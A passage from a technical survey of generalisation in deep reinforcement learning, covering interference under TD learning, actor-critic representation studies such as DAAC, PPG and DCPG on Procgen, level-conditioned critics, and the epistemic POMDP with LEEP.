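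Contrastive RL avoids bootstrapping, but that was not enough to do well on every task. In the maze with 100 million steps, it averaged 76%, more than twice the score of SAC+BC, although its runs varied widely. On the 24-button puzzle, it scored only 12% with a billion steps. More data didn't always help the hierarchical methods either, since SHARSA's score on the cubes fell from 36% with 100 million steps to 21% with a billion.

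### Interference between states

Because a neural network stores all its values in shared weights, training it on one state also changes its predictions elsewhere. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect interference. An agent needs some of it to generalise. In a lookup table, an update to one state leaves all the others unchanged, so training teaches the agent nothing about a state it hasn't visited. But interference can make bootstrapping unstable, because an update that raises $V(s)$ may also raise $V(s')$, and with it the target for $V(s)$. (Updates from different levels can also conflict, which the next section takes up.)

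Lyle and colleagues argue that temporal-difference (TD) learning, the standard name for training on bootstrapped targets, weakens interference. They start with a lookup table and split the value function into components according to how each one changes between successive states. If a component's expected value at the next state is $\lambda_i$ times its current value, the error in that component shrinks over training time $t$ as

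$$e^{-(1-\gamma\lambda_i)t}.$$

This $\lambda_i$ is unrelated to the $\lambda$ in GAE. A component that is the same in every state has $\lambda_i = 1$, so its error shrinks at rate $1-\gamma$. A component that changes sign at every step has $\lambda_i = -1$, so its error shrinks at rate $1+\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the second rate is 199 times the first. Training on observed returns reduces the error in every component at the same rate.

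For example, suppose an agent alternates forever between two rooms, earning 1 each time it leaves room A and nothing when it leaves room B. With a discount factor of 0.99, the true values of the rooms are about 50.25 and 49.75. If both estimates start at zero and the learning rate is 0.1, 20 rounds of TD learning recover about 99% of the difference between the two values but only 2% of their average. The same number of updates on observed returns recovers 88% of both.

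Early in training, TD targets contain sharp differences between neighbouring states but little of the value function's broad shape, which emerges only as rewards pass back through many updates. A network that fits these targets has to learn the sharp differences first. Lyle and colleagues analysed how finite update steps change the network and concluded that large, irregular early errors push it towards weights where an update at one state has little effect on others. In a small test, they trained networks on rapidly varying targets and then on a real value function, and the networks predicted values poorly for states between those they had trained on.

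The theory defines smoothness by how values change from one time step to the next. Depending on the game, sharp changes over time may or may not also force a network to separate similar images, so the argument needed a test on trained agents.

### Critics, actors and untrained networks

To measure interference, the group updated a network on one recorded step at a time and noted how its predictions changed across a set of states. The changes from each update formed one row of a matrix, and the rank of this matrix is the "update rank". The rank is 1 if every update changes the predictions in the same pattern, and full if each update changes only the prediction for its own state, as in a lookup table. A high update rank indicates weak generalisation between states.

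In Atari games with frequent rewards, deep Q-networks developed a higher update rank than untrained networks. Agents trained without any reward kept a low rank, so training alone doesn't explain the rise. This difference fits the claim that irregular value targets cause the rise.

The group then compared policy-gradient agents on Procgen, using 10 training levels per game. PPO's actor and critic shared a network, while DAAC, another actor-critic method, used separate ones. Early in training, DAAC's critic, which learned only from value targets, had a higher update rank than the other networks in every game. DAAC's actor, which received no gradients from the critic's loss, had a much lower early rank than PPO's shared network in several games, including BigFish, Heist and Miner. Later, the actors' rank sometimes passed that of the DAAC critic.

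These comparisons link value learning to weaker interference, but critics and actors also predict different things, which could affect the update rank. The group measured this rank on training levels, so a low rank doesn't guarantee a good score on new levels.

### Copying an agent into a fresh network

If early value targets damage a network, a new network trained to copy only the finished policy should avoid the damage. Lyle and colleagues tested this by training new networks to match the action probabilities of their PPO agents on stored observations. On unseen Procgen levels, the copies did significantly better than the originals in BigFish, CaveFlyer, Chaser, Climber and BossFight. The copies' generalisation gap was generally no larger than the originals', and sometimes smaller.

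On Atari, the group compared networks that copied a Q-network's values with networks that imitated its actions. Both were more consistent than the original Q-network when noise altered the screen, and the networks that imitated actions were the most robust. This suggests that values may be harder to generalise from than the behaviour they produce.

The Procgen result doesn't show that TD learning caused the original weakness, because copying a finished policy not only removes the value targets but also gives the new network fixed targets. Igl and colleagues also note from earlier work that copying can improve test accuracy in image classification even when the data never change.

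Their own method, the repeated copying described in the first section, raised the average test score across six Procgen games, even though all the agents already used weight decay, which penalises large weights and is a standard way to reduce overfitting. In these experiments, the copies also trained on the game's rewards while they imitated the old agent, and performance was lower without this reward training.

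### How early targets leave lasting damage

Igl and colleagues returned to image classification to find out what problem is fixed by training a new network to copy an old one. They took networks whose test accuracy was lower because their data had been altered early in training, and trained new networks using only the labels the old ones gave to the training images. The new networks matched the test accuracy of a network that had never seen altered data. The old networks' outputs on the training images were therefore good enough to learn from, even though their internal features generalised poorly.

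The group suggests this happens because networks keep "legacy features" from earlier training if these are still useful, even when better ones exist. To test this, they trained networks for 700 passes on data in which some examples were missing or had wrong labels, then for 800 passes on the full, correct data. They varied how much of the early data was correct. After the first phase, they froze each network's features and retrained only the last layer on the correct data to see how useful the features were.

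Features that supported a test accuracy of only about 30% did little lasting harm, while those that supported about 60% led to a marked drop in final accuracy. Networks seem to replace nearly useless features but build on mediocre ones. In the harmful cases, the final networks also relied on more features, as predicted, because a network needs more features to tell all the images apart when those features generalise less well.

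In reinforcement learning, early critics and policies are often partly right, so they may well produce mediocre features of this kind. The experiments don't show how often this happens, because the group deliberately avoided the feedback between an agent's behaviour and its data.

Networks can also become worse at fitting new targets, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Legacy features are a separate problem, because they lowered test accuracy while barely changing training accuracy. Final accuracy was also high with the worst early features, which Igl and colleagues take as evidence that inactive neurons were not the main cause of their result.

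Loss of plasticity matters most for an agent whose data keep changing, because a network that can no longer adapt will value new states poorly. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* reviews several symptoms of this loss. Agents overfit their earliest experience, many neurons stop responding, and the learned features collapse into fewer dimensions. The paper also introduces the "spike ratio", which divides the largest absolute weight in a layer by the 99th percentile of the layer's absolute weights. The ratio grew faster when agents reused each piece of data more often.

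Much of this work concerns Q-learning agents that reuse old data, but *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) examines plasticity loss in agents that learn from fresh data. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) studies it in PPO agents with continuous actions and relates it to the standard deviation of the policy, which sets how widely the agent explores. The paper notes that many measures correlate with plasticity loss, but that researchers have not clearly identified its causes. A remedy that lowers one of these measures may therefore not fix the underlying problem.

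### Remedies and their effect on unseen levels

*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning* combines several remedies, the first of which controls the bootstrapped target. It describes a feedback loop that can begin when an action earns a reward. Training raises the action's estimated value in the current state and also in the next state, because the two look similar. The maximum in the target is then more likely to select the same action, which raises the original estimate further. In the extreme case, replaying a step with a reward of 1 at $\gamma = 0.99$ could push its value towards 100, even if no other reward follows.

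To break the loop, the method prevents the target from using the same action again after a positive reward. It also separates choosing actions from evaluating them, as double Q-learning does, caps the targets using observed returns, averages the estimates of several networks, and resets a layer when its spike ratio gets too high.

On unseen levels in Procgen's easy mode, the normalised score averaged 0.40, compared with 0.33 for PPO. The interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores, was 0.39, compared with 0.27 for PPO. The gains were large in BigFish, Dodgeball and StarPilot, where rewards are frequent, and smaller in Chaser, Heist and Maze.

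This is a direct measurement on new levels, but it doesn't show which of the changes helped. The only comparison was with PPO, which differs from Q-learning in many other ways. The ban on repeated actions could itself cause errors. If an agent should keep walking right to collect a row of coins, the rule makes the target use a worse action, so the estimate may be too low.

Another remedy replaces the squared error in the critic's loss with a classification loss. When the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, every value lies between 0 and 1, so the critic can treat it like a probability. For an estimate $q$ and a target $y$, the binary cross-entropy loss is

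$$-y\log q - (1-y)\log(1-q).$$

Cross-entropy loss is more sensitive than squared error to small differences between low values, which are common when the goal is far away. An estimate of 0.02 for a target of 0.01 has the same squared error as an estimate of 0.51 for a target of 0.50, but it adds about 16 times as much to the cross-entropy loss.

Park and colleagues found that cross-entropy generally worked better than squared error, and that SHARSA learned faster and scored higher with it. Another classification loss, HL-Gauss, which spreads each target over a range of value bins, gave no significant improvement in their early tests. But SAC+BC used cross-entropy in the main experiments and still failed on the long tasks, so a better loss did not make up for a long chain of targets.

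The same experiments used layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each layer to keep them in a steady range, but bias still accumulated on the combination lock. The Q-learning agents that beat PPO on unseen Procgen levels used no normalisation layers, so normalisation can't explain their advantage. Park and colleagues designed their tests to exclude new levels, both when comparing losses and when using normalised networks.

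## Can learning accurate values make a policy worse in new environments?

Accurate value estimates, like wrong ones, may make a policy worse in new environments when the actor and critic share a network. A critic can become accurate on its training levels by learning to recognise them. The policy may then come to depend on the features the critic uses to recognise those levels, which don't help on a new level.

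### Two levels that start alike

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with two levels of Ninja, a platform game in Procgen. The agent earns 10 for reaching a goal, which is always to its right, and nothing otherwise. At the start of both levels, the player, the bombs and the platform are in equivalent positions, although the colours and backgrounds differ. A PPO agent takes 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other. With $\gamma$ at 0.999, the starting values are therefore

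$$10 \times 0.999^{24} \approx 9.76 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 10 \times 0.999^{50} \approx 9.51.$$

The best action in both levels is to move right. The end of the level is out of view, so the agent cannot tell from the visible layout which value is correct. A critic can predict both values correctly only by memorising the levels, for example by learning that a black background goes with a high value and a blue one with a lower value. Predicting the value therefore takes more information than choosing the action, which Raileanu and Fergus call the policy-value representation asymmetry. On a new level, the agent cannot know how far away the goal is, but it can still move towards it.

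Advantages depend much less than values on the length of the level. If an otherwise perfect agent stands still for one step, it reaches the goal one step later and loses 0.1% of the value. The advantage of standing still is therefore −0.0098 in the short level and −0.0095 in the long one. The two starting values differ by 0.25, but these advantages differ by only 0.00025, which would be very hard to detect in noisy training targets.

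Trained agents showed signs of this memorisation. In one Ninja level, the value estimate of a PPO agent trained on 200 levels rose almost linearly during the episode, as the true value does, while the estimate of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not. In Ninja, Climber and Jumper, the predicted starting values also varied less between levels when the agent had trained on more of them.

### Predicting advantages instead of values

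An obvious remedy, giving the actor and the critic fully separate networks, had made agents learn much less in earlier Procgen experiments, even on their training levels. Policy gradients are noisy and often close to zero, and the critic's loss gives a shared network a steadier signal for learning useful features.

Raileanu and Fergus therefore separated the networks but gave the policy network something else to predict. In their method, decoupled advantage actor-critic (DAAC), the policy network maximises

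$$J_\pi + \alpha_s S - \alpha_a\,\mathbb E\big[(A_\theta(s_t,a_t) - \hat A_t)^2\big].$$

Here $J_\pi$ is PPO's clipped objective, $S$ is a bonus for keeping the policy random enough to explore, and the last term trains an extra output, $A_\theta$, to predict the GAE estimate $\hat A_t$. That estimate uses values from the separate critic. Training makes nine passes over each batch for the critic and one for the policy.

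A second version, IDAAC, also tries to hide the order of events from the policy. A small network, the discriminator, receives the policy network's features for two observations from the same episode and estimates the probability $D$ that the first came earlier. The policy network learns to minimise

$$-\tfrac12\log D - \tfrac12\log(1-D),$$

which is smallest when $D$ is one half and the discriminator can only guess. Features that reveal how many steps remain would also reveal the order of the observations, so this loss discourages them. It could do harm in a task where the best action depends on the time left, and Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge that it won't suit every problem.

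The strongest competitor was phasic policy gradient, or PPG, which Karl Cobbe and colleagues had designed to learn from less experience. PPG also has separate networks, but it deliberately trains the policy network on values. After every 32 rounds of ordinary updates, it uses the data from all 32 rounds to minimise

$$\mathbb E\Big[\tfrac12\big(V_\theta(s)-\hat R\big)^2\Big] + \beta\,\mathbb E\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

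The first term trains an extra output of the policy network to predict the value target $\hat R$. The second penalises changes in the action probabilities, so that this training changes the network's features but not its behaviour.

Raileanu and Fergus trained each method on 200 easy levels per game and scaled the scores so that PPO's was 100. On new levels, IDAAC averaged 163.7 and PPG 152.2. On the training levels, PPG led 144.5 to 132.2. We would expect this pattern if IDAAC overfits less. The adversarial loss contributed little, since DAAC scored 162.3 without it and scores varied by about 6 points between runs. In Ninja, the game that motivated the method, IDAAC's raw score was 6.8 and PPG's was 6.6. IDAAC led PPG by much more in BigFish, Plunder and Climber.

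The group tested two partial versions of DAAC. One kept the separate networks, but its policy network predicted values instead of advantages. The other predicted both values and advantages from a single shared network. In most games, both scored lower than DAAC on new levels, so separating the networks and predicting advantages each seemed to help. But both versions also scored lower on the training levels, so some of DAAC's lead may come from learning the games better rather than from overfitting less.

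In another test, Raileanu and Fergus changed the backgrounds of 1,000 recorded observations. The features and predicted advantages of DAAC and IDAAC changed less than the features and predicted values of PPO and PPG, but the action probabilities were about equally sensitive in all the methods. They consider this last result inconclusive because several Procgen actions have the same effect. The test therefore doesn't show whether the steadier features made the agents behave more consistently.

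Raileanu and Fergus say they have no firm theoretical argument for why predicting the advantage improves generalisation. They suggest that it may discourage the network from memorising episode length, or that advantages may be more closely related to the underlying state than to its appearance. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) nonetheless uses DAAC for a task where the expected return depends heavily on how much of a run's budget remains.

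### Why a worse value fit can go with a better test score

Raileanu and Fergus also trained PPO agents, whose actor and critic share a network, on 200 to 10,000 levels. In most games, agents trained on more levels scored higher on new levels but ended with a higher value loss, meaning their critics fitted the training targets less well. In a single environment, we would usually expect agents that score higher to have a lower value loss.

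This correlation is weak evidence that accurate values cause harm. Training on more levels gives the policy more varied experience and makes values harder to memorise, because the agent visits each level less often. Adding levels could therefore raise both the value loss and the test score without either affecting the other. DAAC's critic fitted its values accurately while its policy generalised well, so any harm from accurate values seems to depend on the policy sharing features with the critic.

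### Critics that memorise

Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, blame poor performance in new environments on the critic's failure to generalise. When the total amount of experience is fixed, adding training levels leaves fewer samples for each level. They argue that the critic then memorises the states it has seen. It may be wrong about other states, even in the training levels.

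Their evidence is a measure called stiffness. If $g(s)$ is the gradient of the value loss at state $s$, the stiffness between two states is the cosine of the angle between their gradients:

$$\rho(s,s') = \frac{g(s)\cdot g(s')}{\lVert g(s)\rVert\,\lVert g(s')\rVert}.$$

When the stiffness between two states is 1, an update that improves the critic's value estimate for one state also improves its estimate for the other. When stiffness is near 0, the update has little effect on the other estimate, and when it is below 0, the update makes the other estimate worse. Moon and colleagues trained PPG agents on between 1 and 200 levels, and in most games the critic's average stiffness fell as the number of levels rose.

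This average mixes pairs of states from the same level with pairs from different levels. With one training level, every pair comes from the same level, but with 200 equally common levels, only about 0.5% do. If gradients are less similar between levels than within them, the average would therefore fall as levels are added, even if stiffness within each level stayed the same. The result shows that an update on one state helps less on other states across the whole training set, but it doesn't establish that the critic memorises more within each level.

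The group then regularised PPG's critic in two separate ways, by lowering its discount factor from 0.999 to 0.995 and by adding a penalty of $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}V(s)^2$ to its loss, with $\alpha$ at 0.05. Each change raised the average score by about 10 points on both training and new levels. But the regularised critics' estimates stopped rising too early and were still biased at the end of training.

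The gain from a lower discount seems to conflict with the account based on level length. In the two Ninja levels, lowering the discount to 0.995 gives starting values of 8.87 and 7.78, which increases the difference between them from 0.25 to about 1.1. If fitting such differences were the main cause of poor generalisation, we would expect a lower discount to worsen generalisation in games like Ninja. However, the gain is an average over 16 games, many of which give frequent rewards. In those games, a lower discount makes values depend less on the distant parts of a level.

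### Training the critic later

Moon and colleagues wanted a restraint that would fade during training. Their method, delayed-critic policy gradient (DCPG), returns to a single shared network. For 32 rounds, it improves the policy while a penalty holds the value estimates steady. It then trains the critic on the data from all 32 rounds while another penalty holds the policy steady. Because the critic lags behind the improving policy, its estimates are too low early in training, but in most games they later reach the true values. In 12 of the 16 games, DCPG's critic had higher stiffness than PPG's at every number of levels.

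The next table compares the scores that Raileanu and Fergus reported with those from Moon and colleagues, who reran the earlier methods. PPO scores 100 in every column.

| Method | 2021: training levels | 2021: new levels | 2022: training levels | 2022: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 | 99.7 | 129.9 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 | 104.4 | 136.7 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 | 136.7 | 160.3 |
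| DCPG | – | – | 148.9 | 184.5 |

In the rerun, DAAC and IDAAC scored well below PPG. Moon and colleagues used the original code with the one set of settings its developers recommended, and found that some games needed different settings to reproduce the published scores. On new Plunder levels, DAAC scored 5.6 in the rerun, compared with 20.7 in the original. The claim that a policy generalises better when its network never learns values therefore depends on how researchers tune the methods.

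DCPG's lead may also depend on the implementation. When another group reimplemented both methods, its PPG scored about 10% higher on new levels than the original, and its DCPG scored about 10% lower than Moon and colleagues had reported. Together, these differences are enough to remove DCPG's 15% lead over PPG.

A delayed critic could help by supplying better advantages or by giving the policy better features. To separate these effects, Moon and colleagues ran a further experiment in which a second critic, with its own network and no delay, computed the advantages. The delayed critic only trained the features it shared with the policy. This version scored 174.4 on new levels, compared with 160.3 for PPG and 184.5 for the full method, so it kept more than half of the full method's gain over PPG.

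This result is evidence against the claim that value training always harms a policy's features, but it is consistent with the weaker claim that the harm depends on how the network learns the values.

### What the two accounts mean by accurate

Raileanu and Fergus measured accuracy on the agent's training data. They argue that the better a critic fits those data, the more it must rely on details of particular levels. Moon and colleagues wanted a critic that is also accurate in states the agent has not visited. A critic that has memorised its training data would be accurate on those data but inaccurate in unvisited states, so both groups could be describing the same critic.

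Raileanu and Fergus let the critic fit its training levels closely but prevent its gradients from updating the policy, whereas Moon and colleagues limit how closely the critic fits those levels and let the policy learn from its features. The second approach makes sense only if values contain some information that is useful on every level, such as whether an enemy is close.

### How actor and critic features specialise

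In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) measured what the actor and critic learn when they don't share features. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The table shows how separating the two networks changed the information in the features of PPO agents on Procgen.

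| Information about | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| the future return | +37% | +41% |
| the action taken between two successive observations | +23% | −48% |
| whether two observations are successive | −96% | +324% |

The critic's features contained more information than the actor's about the level and about how one observation leads to the next, but less about actions. Garcin and colleagues explain why with an example in which an agent inspects parts on an assembly line, accepting good ones and rejecting faulty ones. To act perfectly, the agent needs to know only whether the current part is faulty. The value of acting perfectly depends on how many parts are left, not on whether the current part is faulty, since a perfect agent earns the same reward either way. The smallest set of features that predicts the value would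 therefore be useless for choosing an action.

PPO with separate networks outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters, which suggests that the advantage of separate networks isn't just extra room for both kinds of information. It also outperformed shared PPO on both training and new levels, with a policy network that predicted neither values nor advantages. This contradicts the earlier finding that fully separate networks barely learn. Training schedules may explain the difference, because the separate policy network was trained for one pass over each batch and the separate value network for nine, while the shared network was trained for three.

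### A bound on the generalisation gap

Garcin and colleagues connect level information to performance through a bound that builds on earlier work by Martín Bertrán and colleagues. Let $I(Z_A;L)$ be the information that the actor's features $Z_A$ contain about the training level, let $|L|$ be the number of training levels, and let $D/2$ be the largest size that a value can have. Then

$$\text{generalisation gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(Z_A;L)}.$$

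If the features contain no information about the level, the bound is zero. Suppose instead that values lie between 0 and 10, so $D$ is 20, and that the features identify each of 200 equally common levels perfectly. The information is then $\ln 200$, or about 5.3, and the bound is 4.6. Cutting the information by 20% lowers the bound only to 4.1. With 10,000 levels, the bound is about 0.9 even if the features identify every level. For comparison, Raileanu and Fergus measured a gap of 1.4 for PPO in Ninja with 200 training levels.

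The bound limits how large the gap can be but doesn't predict its actual size. A network may identify a level without using that information to choose actions. It may also be impossible to remove all the level information without removing something the policy needs. On the assembly line, one batch may have more faulty parts than another, so even the correct sequence of decisions contains information about the batch.

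The measurements confirm that level information is a poor predictor of how different algorithms rank. Separating the networks lowered the share of the available level information in the actor's features from 65% to 52% in PPO, but raised it from 70% to 76% in PPG. PPG's actor kept much more level information than PPO's, yet PPG performed better.

Garcin and colleagues explain this by dividing what features reveal about value into two parts:

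$$I(Z;V) = I(Z;V\mid L) + \big[I(Z;L) - I(Z;L\mid V)\big].$$

The first term is information about value that holds within any level. The bracketed part is information from knowing which level it is. They varied how much data PPG used when it trained the policy network on values. The additional updates accounted for most of the rise in level information, but the agent's scores rose only when each update used a large and varied batch. This suggests that the network learns signs of value that hold across levels from varied data, and that these can outweigh the harm from memorised ones.

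The same study tested advantage prediction, the most distinctive part of DAAC. Adding it to the actor made no noticeable difference to performance in PPO, PPG or DCPG.

### How the critic affects the data

Surprisingly, the table of features shows that PPO's actor had 37% more information about future returns after it was separated from the critic, although it wasn't trained to predict them. The two networks were then linked only through the critic's contribution to the advantage estimates.

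Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations. The actor might have become better at extracting value information from its observations, or the agent might have started visiting places where observations reveal more about value. The actor extracted about the same share of the available information before and after separation (89% and 90%), but the observations contained more of it after separation. They concluded that the critic pushes the policy towards data that make the critic's own predictions easier.

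To change the critic's influence, the researchers added an objective called MICo to its training, which makes the distance between two states' features reflect the difference in their values. In most cases, the agent's observations then carried more information about value, which was generally associated with worse performance. In PPO, however, combining MICo in the critic with advantage prediction in the actor improved performance sharply, although neither helped alone. This interaction has no clear explanation, but it shows a result for one network can depend on how the other is trained.

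A critic can therefore also affect performance on new levels by changing which situations the policy trains on.

### When many levels share one critic

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, point out a cost of not memorising levels. If a critic can't tell two environments apart, it learns their average value. For environment $z$, the error is

$$e_z(s) = V_z(s) - \bar V(s),$$

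where $V_z$ is the true value in that environment and $\bar V$ is the average over the environments that look the same to the critic. With full returns, every advantage estimate in environment $z$ is then too high by $e_z(s)$.

In one of their examples, two environments look identical. The better action earns 1 in the easy environment and 0.2 in the hard one, while the worse action earns 0.9 in the easy environment and 0 in the hard one. As the policy comes to prefer the better action, the average value approaches 0.6. Relative to that average, the worse action in the easy environment has an advantage of +0.3, and the better action in the hard environment has an advantage of −0.4. As with other baseline errors, the average update is still correct, but many individual samples push the policy the wrong way.

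Liu and colleagues analysed a simplified setting with one decision, fixed rewards and the same best action in every environment. Learning reaches that action whether the baseline is each environment's own exact value or the average value across environments. With separate values, every update after some point makes the best action more likely, but some updates keep making it less likely under the average if its reward differs between environments. This doesn't guarantee that separate values give a higher score after a given number of steps.

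GAE can cancel much of this error. If $e_z$ is the same in every state of a long episode, the shift in the advantage is

$$e_z\,\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma\lambda},$$

which is about 2% of $e_z$ at $\gamma = 0.999$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. The error matters more if it changes during the episode or if the episode is about to end.

To fix this, the group gave the critic, but not the actor, the number of the current training level. One version rescales and shifts the critic's features for each level, and another has a separate output for each level. Because the actor never receives the level number, the agent can act in a new environment without one.

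Tests on CartPole, where an agent balances a pole, support the explanation. Separate outputs improved learning when one level had a gravity of 10 and the other 50, but made no difference when both had the same gravity. Adding outputs also gave no benefit when the researchers sent all the data to one of them, so the improvement did not come from the additional parameters.

On BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, the group trained agents on 100 terrains and tested them on 100 new ones. The average return was 90.7 with an ordinary critic, 155.6 with rescaled features and 190.4 with separate outputs. Completely separate critics for each terrain learned much more slowly, because they could not share what they learned. When the actor as well as the critic received the level number, returns collapsed on training and new terrains.

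On new Procgen levels, the two versions raised the average score by 21.2% and 40.8% over an ordinary critic. These figures are not comparable with the earlier Procgen results, because half of the training levels were hard. Some of the percentages also compare very low scores. In Miner, the score rose from 0.53 to 0.80, both below the 1.17 that random play scored on easy levels in Keshari's tests.

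### Which explanation fits the ablations

Liu and colleagues' Procgen agents shared an image network between actor and critic, so their gain has two possible explanations. The level number may have improved the advantage estimates. It may also have meant that the shared network no longer had to identify levels from their backgrounds, as Raileanu and Fergus's account would predict. Better advantage estimates probably explain the gain on BipedalWalker, where the actor and critic had separate networks, which rules out better shared features.

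The same experiments count against the idea that accurate values are harmful in themselves. In 11 of the 16 Procgen games, both critics that received the level number ended with a lower value loss than the ordinary critic, and their policies generally did better on new levels. Raileanu and Fergus found the opposite correlation when they varied the number of levels.

The ablations fit best with a more limited form of the asymmetry, in which value training can harm a policy when it makes shared features identify particular levels, but can help when large, varied batches favour features that work across levels. Memorised level features are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because when Garcin and colleagues added advantage prediction to PPG, the share of level information in the actor's features fell from 76% to 63% but performance barely changed.

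## What do the training environments leave undetermined?

An agent can fail on a new level even if its critic gives the exact value of every state in the training levels and its policy plays those levels perfectly. Many policies can play the training levels equally well but behave differently on other levels. Even exact values for the training levels don't determine which of these policies is right for a new level.

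### How a fully observed task becomes partly observed

In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) illustrate the problem with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can peek through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that always marks the right enclosure. With a limited number of training zoos, the robot can learn to read all their maps perfectly, so following the map is the best strategy in training. In a new zoo, it may misread the map, and if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, peeking would be the better strategy.

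The map contains everything the robot needs, so the task is fully observed. But a robot that can't reliably read the map is in the same position as one that can't see where the otters are. Ghosh and colleagues describe this as a partially observed decision process. Let $P(\mathcal M \mid \mathcal D)$ be the probability that the true environment is $\mathcal M$, given the training data $\mathcal D$. At the start of each episode, chance picks an environment from this distribution, and the agent doesn't see which one. They call the result the epistemic POMDP, because the hidden information comes from the agent's own lack of knowledge. If the initial beliefs about possible environments are right, a policy's expected return at test time is

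$$J(\pi) = \mathbb E_{\mathcal M \sim P(\mathcal M \mid \mathcal D)}\big[J_{\mathcal M}(\pi)\big].$$

The policy that maximises this average may not be the best policy in any of the possible environments. In one of their examples, two environments are equally likely. Action A earns 1 in one environment and −2 in the other, action B does the reverse, and staying put earns 0 in both. Among policies that ignore the past, always staying put is best on average, although it is the wrong choice in either environment. An agent that remembers its rewards can do better by trying A once. That step earns −0.5 on average, but it reveals the environment, so the agent can earn 1 at every later step.

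A policy that is very likely to be optimal can still be a poor choice. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 per step in 99% of the possible environments and −199 in the rest, while another always gives 0. Always taking the first action is optimal with a probability of 99%, but its average reward is −1 per step. Choosing between the two actions with equal probability gives an average of −0.5.

### Guessing the same label again

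To test the idea, Ghosh and colleagues turned image classification into a game. In each episode, the agent sees one picture of an item of clothing and guesses its label until it is right or has used 20 guesses. Each wrong guess gives a reward of -1. They trained a deep Q-network on 10,000 pictures. In training, the best policy is to name the correct label immediately. On a new picture, the trained agent either got the label right the first time or repeated the same wrong guess until the episode ended.

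Suppose the training data justify a probability of 0.8 that a new picture shows a shirt and 0.2 that it shows a coat. The expected cost then depends heavily on how the agent uses its remaining guesses:

| Strategy | Expected wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | 4.0 |
| Guess "shirt" with probability 0.5 each time | 1.0 |
| Guess "shirt" with probability 0.8 each time | 1.0 |
| Guess "shirt" with probability 2/3 each time | 0.8 |
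| Guess "shirt", then "coat" | 0.2 |

The best strategy is to work through the labels from most to least probable. An agent without memory can't do this, because it sees the same picture each time. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best policy for such an agent is to guess each label with a probability proportional to the square root of the probability that the label is right, which gives the 2/3 in the table.

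One experiment compared the Q-network with two variants. One variant guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other worked through the labels in order. Both variants did better than the Q-network on new pictures, but all three performed equally well on the training pictures, so training scores could not be used to pick out the better strategies.

This may help explain why sampling actions sometimes works better than always taking the most probable one, as it did in Miner. But the right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent should be in each situation. PPO's usual entropy bonus, which rewards random behaviour, doesn't account for that uncertainty. Ghosh and colleagues prove that such general-purpose randomness can leave an agent arbitrarily far from the best test performance.

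### Several policies trained on different levels

It is rarely possible to calculate the probabilities of all the environments that fit the training data. Ghosh and colleagues' method, LEEP, approximates them by training four policies, each on a different random sample of the training levels. Where the policies disagree, the training levels have probably not settled what to do. LEEP combines them into a single policy:

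$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\max_i \pi_i(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \max_i \pi_i(a'\mid s)}.$$

Suppose two policies go left with probability 0.9 and a third goes right with probability 0.9. Averaging them would give left a probability of 0.63, while LEEP gives each direction 0.5, so the third policy counts as much as the other two together. If all three go left with probability 0.9, so does the combined policy. During training, a penalty for differing from the combined policy discourages each policy from memorising behaviour that works only on its own levels.

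The group tested LEEP on four Procgen games with large generalisation gaps, using 200 training levels. It scored higher than PPO on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish. With only 50 Maze levels, PPO's test score fell during training to below that of the untrained network, but LEEP's did not. An ensemble without the penalty also beat PPO in Maze, though by less than LEEP did. Averaging the policies worked worse than taking the maximum.

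### When similar environments are hard to learn together

Ghosh and colleagues' agents have too few training environments. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) prove in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* that even an unlimited supply may not be enough. In their setting, an agent can sample any number of environments and try any action in any state, and the analysis counts only these trials, or queries.

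The first condition, Weak Proximity, requires all environments to have the same states and actions, with rewards that differ by at most $\xi_r$ and transition probabilities that differ by at most $\xi_{tr}$. It also requires a single policy that is close to optimal from the starting state in every environment.

In their hard case, the environments have identical, deterministic dynamics, and one policy is exactly optimal from the start in all of them. Episodes last $H$ steps, the total reward is at most 1, and rewards differ between environments by an amount on the order of $1/H$. Each environment is easy on its own, because a known algorithm can find an optimal policy and its exact value from any state with a modest number of queries. Yet finding a policy that does well on average across environments can take on the order of

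$$\min\big(|\mathcal A|^H,\ 2^d\big)$$

queries, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and $d$ the number of features that describe a state and action. This is the cost of having even a 50% chance of coming within 0.25 of the best linear policy's average return. With two actions, 50 steps and at least 50 features, it comes to about $10^{15}$ queries, ignoring a constant.

A small example shows why exact values for each environment may not help. In two environments, going left leads to a room with two doors, and going right leads to another room. The door that gives a reward of 1 differs between the environments in the left room but is the same in the right room. In either environment, the best achievable value is 1 in both rooms, so these values don't favour either direction. But an agent that can't tell the environments apart can expect only 0.5 after going left. In their proof,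 Malik and colleagues hide the only route that works in every environment among the $|\mathcal A|^H$ routes of a tree.

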